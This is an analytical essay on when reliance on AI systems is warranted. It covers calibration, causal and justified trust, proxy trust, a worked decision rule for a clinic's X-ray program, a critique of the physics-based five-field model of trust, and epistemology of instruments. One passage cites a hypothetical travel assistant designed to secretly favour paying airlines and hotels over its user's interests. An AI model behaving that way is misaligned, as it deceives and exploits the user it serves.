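# Social and environmental conditions that make reliance on AI systems warranted

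## Reliance, trust and what makes reliance warranted

A person relies on an artificial intelligence (AI) system when she acts on its output, or lets it act for her, in a way that leaves her worse off if it fails. One example, from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), is a physician who accepts a medical program's predictions. Governments and companies have mostly tried to determine when such reliance is right by listing properties that a good system should have. The European Commission's expert group on AI settled on seven requirements, including technical robustness, transparency and accountability, and Simion and Kelp's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023) points to similar lists from IBM, Microsoft and Ericsson. But whether reliance is right also depends on a person's surroundings. *The stuff we swim in* (2023), by Powers, Linnyk and colleagues, lists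 five conditions: the culture she lives in, the knowledge available to her, the natural environment, who holds power, and the state of technology.

Suppose a program analyses chest X-rays and recommends whether to start treatment for a lung infection. A city hospital uses it on patients similar to those in the program's training data, and a radiologist there can confirm a result in a few minutes. A district clinic uses the same program with an older X-ray machine, on patients whose illnesses were rare in the training data, and the nearest radiologist is half a day away. The clinic also has a treatment guideline, which its nurses have followed for years with modest, steady results.

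The hospital and the clinic have identical software, but the hospital is right to rely on it, while the clinic would do better to stay with its guideline. Part of the reason is technical. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) note in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a medical classifier can perform well on samples that resemble its training set and poorly on samples whose features were rare there. The road, the radiologist and the guideline account for the rest of the difference.

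### The terms

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to rely on something under uncertainty. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of the people behind it, that make trust in them correct. Either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know she was unqualified. People can also fail to trust someone who is trustworthy, as when a patient dismisses a competent doctor out of prejudice.

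Overreliance and underreliance mean relying on a system more or less than is warranted. Psychologists tend to describe these errors as starting in the user's attitude. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) summarises the literature as holding that overtrust leads to misuse of a system and undertrust to disuse. Calibration is the match between a user's confidence in a system and its actual reliability.

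Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions. A nurse at the clinic may know exactly how often the program errs with her patients and still be wrong to rely on it, because an error could do serious harm or because the guideline would have served the patient better. Calibration concerns her beliefs about the program, but whether she should act on its output depends on what else she could do and on what happens when it fails.

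### Warranted and justified trust

Jacovi and colleagues begin with a common definition of trust between people from sociology, in which one person trusts another if she believes the other will act in her interest and accepts being vulnerable to the other's actions. For AI, they define trust relative to a "contract", a stated requirement for the system, such as classifying correctly or treating racial groups alike. A user trusts a model with respect to a contract if she believes it can fulfil the contract and accepts the risk that it will not. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it actually can fulfil it.

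Trust is warranted, on their account, when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the user's trust would fall if somebody made the model worse. Their example is a polished interface. Projects with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface will often turn out to be right. But if the developer made the model worse and kept the same interface, her trust would not change. It was therefore unwarranted even while the model worked well. They also cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

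This definition also gives researchers a way to measure warranted trust. The researcher measures users' trust, changes how well the model performs (by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle), and measures trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. A survey of whether people trust AI cannot separate warranted from unwarranted trust, and Jacovi and colleagues add that asking users about a trivial task in which they have nothing at stake does not measure trust at all.

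In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi identify a gap in the causal account. Trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, so a user's trust might rise and fall with the quality of the model and yet be far too high throughout. They describe a physician who stops validating a system's outputs because a new feature lets him see summary statistics of its training data. On their reading, his trust is warranted in the causal sense, but he has no good reason to stop checking. They therefore ask for trust that is also justified, meaning that the user has adequate grounds for believing the system reliable. They also define trust by behaviour that an observer can measure, namely relying on a system with little or no monitoring. A physician who thinks a tool useful but still reviews its results therefore trusts it less than a colleague who does not review them.

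Few users can follow a model's reasoning, so most have to judge it by its record or test results. Jacovi and colleagues consider trust based on such evidence warranted only if the evaluation is trustworthy as well as the model, which means that the test cases must resemble the cases the user will meet. Whether trust is warranted therefore depends on where the model is used. An accuracy figure from city hospitals is good evidence for a city hospital. If the clinic's staff trust the program because of the same figure, their trust has some basis, since a worse program would have scored lower, but the figure does not measure how well the program performs on their own patients.

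A highly capable assistant that books travel or manages money can still work against the person using it. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), all researchers at Google or Google DeepMind, argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that justified trust depends on both competence and alignment. The assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do, and it must fit its user's values and interests. Its developer must have the skill to build such an assistant, as well as the motives and commitments to do so. In their example, a user regards her assistant as something like a friend who books holidays to suit her tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. Testing whether the bookings go through would not reveal this bias.

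Manzini and colleagues distinguish two senses in which trust can be justified. Either the person or system trusted is trustworthy, or the user has good reason to think so on the evidence she has. They grant that the first is what ultimately matters but work mainly with the second, because people have to act on the evidence available to them. In this second sense, a user's trust still counts as justified if a developer has deceived her thoroughly enough. They recognise this danger, noting that developers know what a product optimises for and which safety checks it has passed, that users generally do not, and that commercial goals may compete with users' interests. They therefore call for evidence from the design of the assistant, the practices of the company, and outside governance.

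Warranted reliance combines elements of these accounts. It fits how the system performs for the particular person and place, and it rests on grounds that track that performance. If the clinic's staff adopted the program because they liked the salesman, and it happened to suit their patients, their reliance would meet the first condition but not the second. Ferrario and Loi's physician meets only the second.

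### Trust, or only reliance?

Philosophers disagree about whether reliance on AI systems should be called trust. People rely on a chair not to give way and on the weather not to turn suddenly cold, but many philosophers deny that this is trust, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. On the usual view, trust is reliance plus an "extra factor". Candidates for this factor include goodwill, commitment and responsibility, according to Durán and Pozzi's survey of the debate.

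The best argument against applying the concept of trust to AI concerns what happens when things go wrong. The philosopher Annette Baier observed that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. A patient whose doctor has neglected her may fairly demand an explanation or an apology, but it would be absurd to demand one from a car that will not start. An AI system has no goodwill to withdraw and cannot take responsibility, so the complaint has to go to people, and talk of trustworthy machines may help those people avoid it. Al's *(E)-Trust and Its Function* defends the view that trust does not apply to AI, while acknowledging objections, including that some users feel trust towards AI and that people trust animals and institutions.

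Simion and Kelp, by contrast, argue that theories of trust modelled on human psychology demand too much. We can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and answer yes or no, without supposing that it has goodwill or a good character. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and hold that artefacts, like bodily organs, acquire obligations from their functions. A heart that fails to beat at a normal rate is malfunctioning, whatever anyone intended. Similarly, a cancer-detection system that misses the most common tumours is untrustworthy even if its designers intended it to miss them, because its function is to detect tumours. This account seems right about the cancer-detection system but works less well for the holiday assistant, which may perform its function perfectly if that function is to sell paid placements. An account based on function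 therefore needs a way to decide whose purposes determine what a system's function is.

Whether AI programs can be trusted or only relied on, people must still ask when reliance on them is warranted, and a patient who receives the wrong treatment suffers the same harm either way. In a clinic, this means asking whether a program's output is good enough to act on and whether the people who built and sold it deserve trust.

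Stephen Marsh, a computer scientist who has worked on trust for about 30 years, concludes in his textbook chapter *The Elephant in the Room* that people will think of technology in terms of trust whether or not they should. He describes experiments that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass ran in the 1990s, in which people who assessed a computer's performance on that same computer rated it more kindly than people who gave their assessment on another machine, even though they knew it was a computer. Marsh does not dwell on this, but the experiments also bear on whether reliance is warranted, because the difference in ratings came from the setting and not from how well the computer had performed.

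### Proxy trust

Most people cannot test an AI system themselves, so they rely on someone else's judgment of it. Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh call this proxy trust in *What is it like to trust a rock?* (2022), a paper on how people decide to trust machines and other artefacts. Powers, Linnyk and colleagues find that proxy trust is central to the standard picture of AI regulation, in which regulators set rules for developers and certify their systems, and users then trust a system because they trust its developer and the regulators.

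Some writers consider this the only workable basis for public trust. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), by Bran Knowles and John Richards, compares AI with other institutions that people depend on without knowing anyone inside them. It argues that the public needs to believe that the wider system of rules and enforcement leads organisations to build sound AI and use it responsibly. In Lancaster University's announcement of the paper, *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Knowles said that the public cannot judge individual AI systems and should not have to.

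They are surely right that ordinary users cannot audit models, but proxy trust carries over the faults of whatever it rests on. A developer may signal trustworthiness by announcing that it complies with a set of procedures, which *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) calls procedural trust, but such an announcement is easy to make. Alemi's patients presumably assumed that somebody had checked her degree. People can also transfer trust to something new without re-examining whether it is warranted. In *What's It Like to Trust an LLM*, Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025) argue that people have long trusted the non-profit gatekeepers of knowledge, and that companies selling language models (systems that generate text, such as ChatGPT) now benefit from a trust they did not earn. They add that a user may trust the model because she trusts the company, or come to trust the company because the model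 seems good.

The causal test of Jacovi and colleagues also applies when trust depends on a certifier. A certificate gives the clinic a reason to rely on the X-ray program if poor performance on patients like the clinic's would lead the certifier to refuse or withdraw the certificate. If the certifier tested the program only in large hospitals, the clinic is trusting a judgment about how the program performs on other patients. It also matters whether those who vouch for a system have anything to lose if it fails, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that an expert who assesses a model need not be vulnerable to its decisions.

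### A decision rule

The following rule uses simple arithmetic to illustrate how a person's surroundings affect whether reliance on an AI system is warranted. The numbers are invented, and none of the authors above proposes the rule.

Let p be the chance that an output is correct for the kind of case at hand. Let b be the benefit of acting on a correct output, h the harm of acting on a wrong one, and a the value of the best alternative, which at the clinic is the guideline. Checking an output costs k, in time, money or skill. Assume for the moment that a check always catches an error and that the user then falls back on the alternative. The expected values are:

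- relying without checking: pb − (1 − p)h
- checking every output first: pb + (1 − p)a − k
- using the alternative from the start: a

Subtracting the first line from the second gives (1 − p)(a + h) − k, so checking is better than not checking whenever k is less than (1 − p)(a + h). That product is the chance of an error multiplied by what the user saves by catching one.

Suppose b = 10, h = 40 and a = 4 at both the hospital and the clinic. At the hospital, the program is right 95% of the time and checking reduces the payoff by 1. Unchecked reliance is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, checked reliance is worth 9.5 + 0.2 − 1 = 8.7, and the guideline is worth 4, so the hospital should use the program and have the radiologist check the results. At the clinic, the program is right 80% of the time and checking reduces the payoff by 6. Unchecked reliance is worth 8 − 8 = 0 and checked reliance is worth 8 +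 0.8 − 6 = 2.8, so the clinic does better with the guideline, which is worth 4. Checked reliance is still better than unchecked reliance there, because 6 is below the threshold of 8.8. With these payoffs, unchecked reliance is better than the guideline only if p exceeds 0.88.

Changing one number at a time reverses the clinic's answer.

| Situation | Unchecked | Checked | Alternative | Best choice |
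|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic as described | 0 | 2.8 | 4 | Alternative |
| Program as reliable here as in the city (p = 0.95) | 7.5 | 3.7 | 4 | Rely unchecked |
| Errors less harmful (h = 10) | 6 | 2.8 | 4 | Rely unchecked |
| Worse alternative (a = 1) | 0 | 2.2 | 1 | Check, then rely |
| Cheap checking (k = 1) | 0 | 7.8 | 4 | Check, then rely |

Better local data or a newer X-ray machine could raise p. A follow-up visit that caught wrong treatments early would lower h, and a video link to a radiologist would lower k. The row with the worse alternative is uncomfortable because the clinic becomes right to use the program when its other options get worse, even though the program is as unreliable as before. Such situations are not unusual in medicine, where, as Ferrario and Loi note, consulting another expert or ordering more tests may be unfeasible or too expensive.

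What a user knows about a program can change whether reliance is warranted, even when all these quantities stay the same on average. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that does no better than a coin toss overall but is right more often on some types of case than on others. A user who learns the pattern can predict when to believe it. Suppose half of the clinic's patients are adults and half are children, and the program is right 95% of the time for adults and 65% for children, so the average is still 80%. A nurse who knows only the average should not rely on the program, but one who knows both figures can rely on it for adults (worth 7.5) and follow the guideline for children (worth 4), for an average of 5.75.

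Real checks also miss errors. If the hospital's radiologist caught only half of the program's errors, a check would save 1.1 on average instead of 2.2, barely more than k. Manzini and colleagues worry about users who depend on an assistant for high-risk tasks in which they have no expertise, such as managing their finances, and who may be unable to challenge its recommendations. For these users, a check may take only a few minutes, so that k is low, and still catch few errors.

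The rule takes p as given, so it leaves out how the user arrived at p and whether they would notice if it changed. Both bear on whether reliance is warranted. If the clinic's staff adopted the program because of a good demonstration, and it happened to be right 95% of the time with their patients, the rule would favour using it. But if an update then lowered the figure to 80%, the demonstration would not help them notice, and they would carry on as before.

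The rule also treats gains and losses as though they fell on one person, and leaves out whether anyone is accountable for a failure. Jacovi and colleagues use the example of a credit score. The loan officer who relies on it risks a default, while the applicant risks losing a loan she deserved, yet only the officer decides whether to check the score. The formula can account for compensation to a wrongly refused applicant, which would lower h for her, but it has no term for whether she can get an explanation or have a person review her case.

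## The five-field model of trust in AI

The clinic's decision rule took the program's reliability, the harm of an error and the cost of a check as given. In *The stuff we swim in*, Powers and colleagues try to model the surroundings that affect such quantities, and to show why regulating developers is not enough. They build the model in three stages, drawn as a triangle, a square and a pentagon.

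The article dates from 2023, when chatbots such as ChatGPT had only recently reached the public. Some commentators held that regulation and explainable AI would make the technology trustworthy, while others thought that nobody could control it. The article rejects both views because neither takes account of the setting in which people decide whether to trust a system. It expresses particular concern that people had begun to treat chatbots as social actors, much like a teacher or a friend, and to use them for tasks beyond their competence. In one survey it cites, 78% of respondents were willing to use ChatGPT to diagnose themselves.

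### The triangle and the square

The triangle represents the usual view of AI governance, which depends on proxy trust. Its corners are the regulators, the companies that create AI systems, and the systems themselves. Powers and colleagues find this view in European law. They read the General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The AI Act, still a draft when they wrote, sorts applications into four levels of risk, prohibits those at the highest level, and requires certification for high-risk uses, which include most medical ones.

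The article accepts that this arrangement can work where little changes, as with compulsory vehicle inspections, which it associates with fewer road accidents. Its counterexample is the cum-ex scandal, in which traders claimed refunds of a dividend tax they had never paid. The authorities discovered the loopholes only after traders had begun exploiting them. Regulators also have to weigh conflicting interests, which makes them slow, and the rules they eventually write often go too far. The article argues that this favours big technology companies, because they have the resources to stay ahead.

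The square adds two things to the triangle. The first is a wider set of actors, each with its own aims: governments and regulators, powerful organisations (including technology companies), academia, and the media (the "commentariat"). The triangle leaves out the possibility that a regulator or company wants something bad for the user. Academics and journalists are included because they have acted as independent authorities on new technology in the past, although the paper raises the concern that industry is taking over basic AI research from universities.

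The other addition is the five fields that surround the actors: culture, knowledge, nature, structural power and technology. The user is drawn as a fish in the middle, and the article's title alludes to a speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace about how hard it is to notice the water one swims in. The psychologist Kurt Lewin used the idea of a social field in the 1930s to picture the many forces that act on someone making a decision.

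According to Powers and colleagues, the effect of any regulation or explanation depends on these fields as the user experiences them. For example, a law might require the maker of the X-ray program to highlight the part of the image that led to each result. A radiologist can judge whether the highlighted patch looks like an infection, but a nurse who has never learned to read X-rays cannot, so the rule helps the hospital much more than the clinic.

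### The pentagon

The square treats all five fields as background. In the pentagon, the AI system moves inside the circle and becomes a fifth actor, while technology also remains a field. The technology field grows over time and compresses the other four, meaning that technology has more and more influence on what people do and the other fields have less. As evidence, the paper mentions that language models had driven the debate on education policy for the past year, and that universities might have to overhaul their courses and assessments. It also describes power moving from governments, academia and the media to the few companies that could afford to train large models, such as OpenAI, whose GPT-4 had cost 100 million dollars to train.

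Powers and colleagues draw their reason for counting technology as an actor from physics. Molecules in a gas collide constantly, and each collision changes their speed and direction, while gravity pulls on all of them. A physicist studying the collisions can treat gravity as constant because it hardly changes between collisions. Powers and colleagues see a similar division in society, where people meet and influence one another every day while norms and technologies change over years. They associate the fast encounters with the Boltzmann equation and the constant background with the Vlasov equation. Researchers who simulate social behaviour usually treat the background as constant too. Models of reputation, for instance, typically give everyone the same fixed norm for judging other people.

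The paper's example of a background force is a norm of respecting the word of elders. A person's knowledge and preferences influence what she does when she meets others, but so does the norm, which pushes her and everyone around her the same way.

An invented case shows when it is safe to treat such a force as constant. Suppose the clinic's nurses follow this norm, and their most senior colleague advises them to act on the X-ray program's output in 80 cases out of 100. The younger nurses start out with the same average view. When two of them discuss the program, they meet halfway, which narrows their differences but leaves the average where it was. Only the norm moves the average, y, by pulling it towards the senior nurse's advice, s:

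dy/dt = 0.5 (s − y), with time in months

Suppose that a series of updates makes the program worse for the clinic's patients, and the senior nurse lowers her figure by one point a month. After six months, s is 74 and y is about 76. A researcher who treated her advice as constant would have predicted 80, about four points too high. If she instead lowers her figure by ten points a month, s falls to 20 and y to about 39, so the same prediction is about 41 points too high. Treating the background as constant works only while it changes slowly compared with how quickly people respond to it. Powers and colleagues argue that AI has made technology change too fast for this simplification to work.

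They also warn that simply adding a second set of equations for the moving fields might leave each person responding to an outdated version of the field, such as last month's norm. To avoid this, they want to derive the behaviour of people and fields together, starting from the correlations between pairs, triples and larger groups of individuals.

### The equation

This approach leads them to what they call generalised Boltzmann–Vlasov equations, but the article does not write one out. The general form is standard in physics. *Transport approaches for the Description of Intermediate-Energy Heavy-Ion Collisions* (2019), a review of methods for simulating collisions between atomic nuclei, splits the change in a population of particles into three parts:

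change in f = free motion + mean field + collisions

Here f(r, p, t) is the density of particles at position r with momentum p at time t. In symbols, with the collisions on the right, the equation is:

∂f/∂t + (p/m)·∇ᵣf − ∇ᵣU·∇ₚf = C[f]

The first term is the rate at which the density changes. The second accounts for particles of mass m drifting from place to place, and the third for the force from the field, which depends on the slope of the potential U. C[f] accounts for collisions. The equation becomes the Boltzmann equation for particles that only drift and collide when U is zero, and the Vlasov equation, in which particles move through a field without colliding, when C[f] is zero.

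In a social version, f might describe how people are distributed across opinions or habits, C[f] their encounters, and U the influence of culture, technology and other factors. Powers and colleagues propose equations of this kind for their model but do not solve them, fit them to data, or specify what a person's "position" or "momentum" would be.

They do suggest how someone might go about solving them. The technology field, φ, is split into a constant mean and a fluctuation around it:

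φ = φ̄ + η

The mean, φ̄, stays in the background, while extra agents in the simulation represent the fluctuation, η. The article calls these agents "virtual" or "effective" because changes in the field generate them and they have no independent existence. Technology becomes an agent in this sense. The article would treat some human institutions similarly, namely what the sociologists Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam call "internal governance units". These bodies, such as certification boards and the World Bank, keep order in a social field and usually support its existing state.

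### What the authors recommend

Powers and colleagues think technology need not keep crowding out the other fields. They want to strengthen those fields so that regulation can have its intended effect, and they begin with education. People who understand the forces acting on them, and how those forces are changing, can form coalitions and change the fields themselves rather than being pushed around like particles.

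They want education to focus more on the use and ethics of AI than on algorithms or statistics. They compare it to road safety, which everyone had to learn once cars were common, even people who never learned to drive. It should start early in school and also reach adults. They warn that it could widen social divisions if it mainly reached people who already had education and money, leaving the rest to be influenced by AI without knowing it. In terms of the decision rule, this teaching might make checking easier. For example, a nurse can ask whether anyone has tested the program on patients like hers even if she doesn't understand neural networks.

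The article also calls for stronger academia and media, on the grounds that developers' own promises are unlikely to achieve much. Companies that have spent heavily on a model may put income before ethics, and some make misleading ethical claims, a practice known as "bluewashing". Legislation arrives late and may then need years of court cases to take effect. In the meantime, a better-informed public, better-informed company boards and independent critics could help. The article also suggests using AI itself in public consultations, citizen science and cooperatives that manage their members' data. It raises the question of when citizens should demand the right to a human decision, given that courts and police forces already use AI without people's meaningful consent.

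These proposals are sensible, but they do not follow from the model alone. If the problem is that technology changes too fast, the most direct remedy would be to slow it down, which would shrink η and restore the slow background. The paper dismisses the calls for a halt that senior researchers were making at the time as "pusillanimous and self-exculpating", and does not consider what a slowdown would do in its own model. One could reply that a halt would itself need regulation, which the paper expects to come too late. Even so, the choice of education and coalitions seems to rest more on democratic theory, which the paper cites on civic dignity and collective action, than on the equations.

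### What the physics adds

Without the physics, the model's claim is that people's surroundings affect whether they trust AI, that technology now changes faster than the rest of those surroundings, and that rules designed for stable conditions will therefore work less well than expected. This can be understood without an equation, so a formal model would be useful only if it made the claim more precise or yielded a prediction. The field model has so far done neither.

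The article's use of the Vlasov equation is part of the difficulty. Anatoly Vlasov devised the equation for plasmas, in which charged particles create the very field that moves them. The field does not have to be constant. As *Transport approaches for the Description of Intermediate-Energy Heavy-Ion Collisions* explains, physicists generally compute the mean field from the particles' own distribution, so the two change together. The equation's defining simplification is that it leaves out collisions. *Network structured kinetic models of social interactions* (Burger, 2020), one of the two works the article cites for its equations, derives a Vlasov-type equation for social behaviour. The derivation requires each encounter to change a person only slightly, but it does not require the background to change slowly.

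A fast-moving field is therefore no reason to introduce an agent. In the nurse example, replacing the constant 80 with advice that changed over time was enough to get the right answer. If the senior nurse also listened to her younger colleagues, a second equation could describe how their views changed hers, and solving the two together would prevent anyone from responding to last month's advice. To include fluctuations, physicists often add a random term to the collision side of the equation.

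The split into φ̄ and η also fits technology poorly, because it is most useful when a quantity fluctuates around a stable average. AI has mostly moved in one direction, so if φ̄ is constant, the "fluctuation" keeps growing until it is larger than the mean. A mean that rose over time would describe this better, but the background field would then contain most of the change, leaving little for the virtual agents to represent.

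The word "agent" also changes meaning. Powers and colleagues present the virtual agents as a formal model of the fact that many people now see language models as agents. But any field that changed quickly would generate virtual agents, including a currency rapidly losing value, which people don't see as an agent. The article's opening pages explain the perception much better. Years of voice assistants had accustomed people to speaking with machines, and chatbots then answered questions on almost any subject in whatever persona the user chose. Powers and colleagues also conclude that safety or danger lies in the people and organisations behind AI, which is difficult to reconcile with a diagram in which the AI system acts alongside those people and organisations.

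In the model's defence, an analogy can direct attention to something researchers have overlooked. Many social simulations hold norms and technology fixed, and the article is right that this will mislead when they change quickly, whatever the equation is called. Social physics also doesn't have to treat people as molecules. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for the discipline, denies that society is literally a physical system and describes the work as building models and repeatedly testing them against data. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models of how opinions spread, reports that newer data have let researchers test such models better, even when the data are indirect or biased.

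Burger's paper illustrates possible next steps. One case is a model of how dialects spread, in which each speaker remembers how often she has heard each variant of a vowel and tends to use the most common one. An earlier version of the model, by James Burridge, reproduced the dialect maps of several countries well. Another case concerns social norms. Each agent gives more weight to an action every time it sees another agent perform it, and then performs the action with the most weight. A few shared norms emerge that nobody built in at the start. A norm of deferring to elders could arise in the same way, from people's encounters rather than from an outside force. Burger leaves open how to handle networks whose links change as quickly as opinions do, which is close to the problem Powers and colleagues are interested in.

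The claim that technology compresses the other fields could also be tested. Each year, researchers could measure how much of the variation in people's reliance on AI is explained by local norms, by what people know and by which tools they have. If the claim is right, norms and knowledge should explain less of the variation over time.

Some sociologists doubt that better data would be enough. In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) criticise the whole tradition of modelling society with tools from physics. Unlike molecules, people can learn what researchers have found out about them and may change their behaviour as a result. Törnberg and Uitermark also argue that such models hide power and institutions and make outcomes look natural or even inevitable. They grant that a simple model can isolate a mechanism, as Thomas Schelling's did in 1971 by showing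 that slight preferences for neighbours of one's own group can produce strong segregation.

Törnberg and Uitermark's complaint is only partly fair to the five-field model, which includes structural power as a field, and the article denies that the present course is inevitable. But saying that a field "compresses" its neighbours makes particular companies' decisions to train and sell particular products sound like a physical process. The recommendations also depend on people learning about the fields and then changing them, a human capacity that Törnberg and Uitermark find missing from social physics. The article does not indicate which term in the equation would represent this capacity.

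Later research has taken up the article's subject more than its use of physics. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which Powers co-wrote, observes that most discussion of AI regulation is qualitative and yields no formal predictions, and uses game theory to make them. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) and *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) cite the article and also use game theory. In their 2025 essay on language models, Powers and colleagues themselves analysed the decision to trust using criteria from Lewis and Marsh, such as competence and predictability.

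### Are these the right five fields?

The article lists the five fields without arguing for them, and they overlap. For example, it uses the cost of training GPT-4, a fact about technology, as evidence about structural power. It also treats knowledge both as a field that surrounds everyone and as something each individual has. The list omits money, though a clinic's budget may determine whether it can pay for a second opinion. It also omits the law, which enters the model only through the regulators.

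The paper includes nature in its list and diagrams but says almost nothing about it. It mentions climate change near the end, as one of several crises from which AI might distract people, but gives no example of how the natural environment could affect trust in an AI system. This is surprising, because such examples are easy to find. The illnesses common in a district can affect how well the X-ray program works there, and a road that floods every spring can affect how long a patient waits for a radiologist.

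Overlap between the fields does little harm if the list is only a set of reminders. Someone deciding whether to rely on the program can ask how each of the five fields affects the program's reliability, the harm of an error, the alternatives and the effort of checking. She can count the clinic's old X-ray machine under either technology or structural power, as long as she counts it once. Overlap is a more serious problem for the claim about compression, because showing that one field is growing at the expense of another requires a way to measure them separately.

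### Explaining trust and justifying it

The article's title and opening are about when trust in technology is justified, but the model describes what influences how much a person actually trusts an AI system. Its fields are forces that can push the person towards a good decision or a bad one. Gulati (2026), in *Earned, Not Manufactured*, finds a similar confusion in discussions of AI policy, which use "trust" both for an attitude that cognitive biases and human-like design can produce and for something a system deserves by meeting standards such as transparency and accountability.

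Powers and colleagues could reply that the two questions are connected. Education and independent research are meant to help users decide how far to trust a particular system, and better-informed decisions are more likely to be right. They also distinguish, in passing, between giving reasons for a decision and showing that it is reasonable. This is a fair defense of the recommendations, but the model itself cannot distinguish a force that informs people from one that changes their trust without informing them.

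The norm of deferring to elders illustrates the problem. Suppose young nurses at two clinics act on an AI program's output because a senior nurse advises them to. The senior nurse at the first clinic has spent two years comparing the program's results with how patients fared, while the one at the second has never used it and is repeating what a salesman told her. The norm is equally strong at both clinics, so the model would predict the same reliance. But if the program got worse, only the first senior nurse would be likely to notice and change her advice, so by the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues, only her juniors' trust is warranted. To capture this difference, the model would have to include whether each field's pull changes when the system gets better or worse, as well as how strong that pull is.

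## Other accounts of how surroundings bear on warrant

The five-field model leaves open how surroundings make a belief better or worse founded. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long worked on this question. Researchers in human-computer interaction have mostly studied what makes people trust machines, though some also model how that trust compares with the machine's performance.

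### Barns and clocks

In an example Alvin Goldman published in 1976, a man named Henry is driving through the countryside and points out a barn to his son. He sees it clearly, and it is a barn. Unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns from the road, and he would have called any of them a barn too. Goldman concluded that Henry does not know he is looking at a barn, although he would have known it in an ordinary district. Some philosophers disagree, but the example has become the standard illustration of how surroundings can undermine a belief formed through good eyesight and sound reasoning.

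The clinic could be in Henry's position. Suppose many people in its district have old lung scars that look like a current infection on an X-ray, and the program cannot tell the two apart. When the program recommends treatment for a patient who does have an infection, the recommendation is correct, but the nurse who follows it is lucky, because the program would have recommended the same for the scarred but healthy people in the waiting room. Following the same recommendation in the city, where such scars are rare, would involve much less luck.

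In the decision rule, the scars lower p, the chance that an output is correct. But the barn example also shows that p is hard to estimate, because it depends on which cases are counted. Henry may be on a road with no façades in a county with hundreds. Similarly, the program's accuracy may differ between adults and children, as in the earlier example, and among adults it may be much worse for former miners. A sensible policy is to estimate p from the narrowest group that the nurse can recognise and for which the clinic has decent data.

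Henry has no reason to suspect any of this, so his belief is reasonable given what he knows. Surroundings can make a person's reliance unwarranted without giving her any sign of it. Readers of news may be in a similar position. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. AI authorship doesn't make an article false, but if careless articles now read as well as careful ones, a reader who judges by polish and happens to pick a careful one is lucky in the same way Henry is.

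### Goldberg on instruments and their makers

Bertrand Russell described a person who reads the correct time from a clock that has stopped. Philosophers usually treat her belief as justified and true but too lucky to be knowledge. Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, suggests that some stopped-clock cases are different because other people may have owed it to her to keep the clock running.

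Goldberg argues that the social practices around instruments can justify people in accepting what instruments "tell" them. Relying on an instrument differs from relying on a speaker because an instrument cannot make a promise or take responsibility. But the practices around it entitle users to expect certain things of designers and manufacturers, above all that the instrument will be reliable and that people can interpret its readings. Users are also entitled to expect that someone will tell them about any innovation that affects how they should use it. Where such practices are in place, people live in what Goldberg calls an epistemically engineered environment, in which others have arranged things so that a person can accept a reading without testing the instrument herself.

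"Expect" can mean that someone ought to do something or that they probably will. A parent can expect a teenager home by ten in the first sense and at midnight in the second. Reliance needs some expectation of the second kind too, and Goldberg links the two by arguing that someone who knows how social practices generally work can infer that people are likely to follow the norms of an established one. He compares this to knowing that people who give directions are usually reliable and that used-car salespeople are not.

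Goldberg argues that when an instrument misleads someone, whether her belief was justified depends on whether the failure reflects an unmet expectation that she was entitled to have. He extends this to upkeep only if there is a practice of it, such as winding watches or checking clocks. In that case, even someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock may lack justification, because somebody failed to do the upkeep she was entitled to expect.

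Oddly, this implies that two travellers could look at identical stopped clocks with identical evidence, and only one would be justified, because only one station employs someone to check the clock. Philosophers who think justification depends on what a person can tell for herself will reject this. The view is less strange as an account of reliance, since people routinely depend on work they never see.

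The clinic may contain both sorts of environment. Its nurses do not test the blood pressure monitor each morning, because a technician calibrates it every year and the manufacturer sends a notice if it finds a fault. Nobody compares the X-ray program's recommendations with what later happened to the patients, and nobody told the staff about last month's update. The nurses may feel equally comfortable with both devices, but their comfort with the monitor rests on work that someone is doing. In terms of the decision rule, upkeep spreads the effort of checking, since one technician's visit serves every nurse and patient for a year.

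### Koskinen's objection

Each of Goldberg's instruments has people who can answer for it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this is no longer true of many AI systems.

She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which is widely accepted among philosophers who study science as a collective activity. Research teams divide their work so finely that often no member could vouch for the whole result. A biologist may be unable to check her colleague's statistics even if she has the time. She has to trust him not to invent data, and to make acceptable choices where the evidence leaves room for them, such as which kind of error to risk more of. This demanding kind of trust can be betrayed, so it makes sense only towards someone who can take responsibility. Scientists reduce their need for it through training, documentation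 and peer review, but peer review still requires them to trust the reviewers.

On this view, a scientist may use an instrument she does not understand as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. To support this, Koskinen cites Goldberg, who describes instruments as products of other people's intellectual work.

Koskinen draws on a distinction by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to someone if she does not know everything about it that bears on its results, though usually she could learn. It is *essentially* opaque to her if she never could, given the kind of being she is. Koskinen holds that many machine learning systems are essentially opaque to all humans, including their developers. If so, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how such a system reaches its results, and a scientist who relies on it has no one to trust for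 that part of the work.

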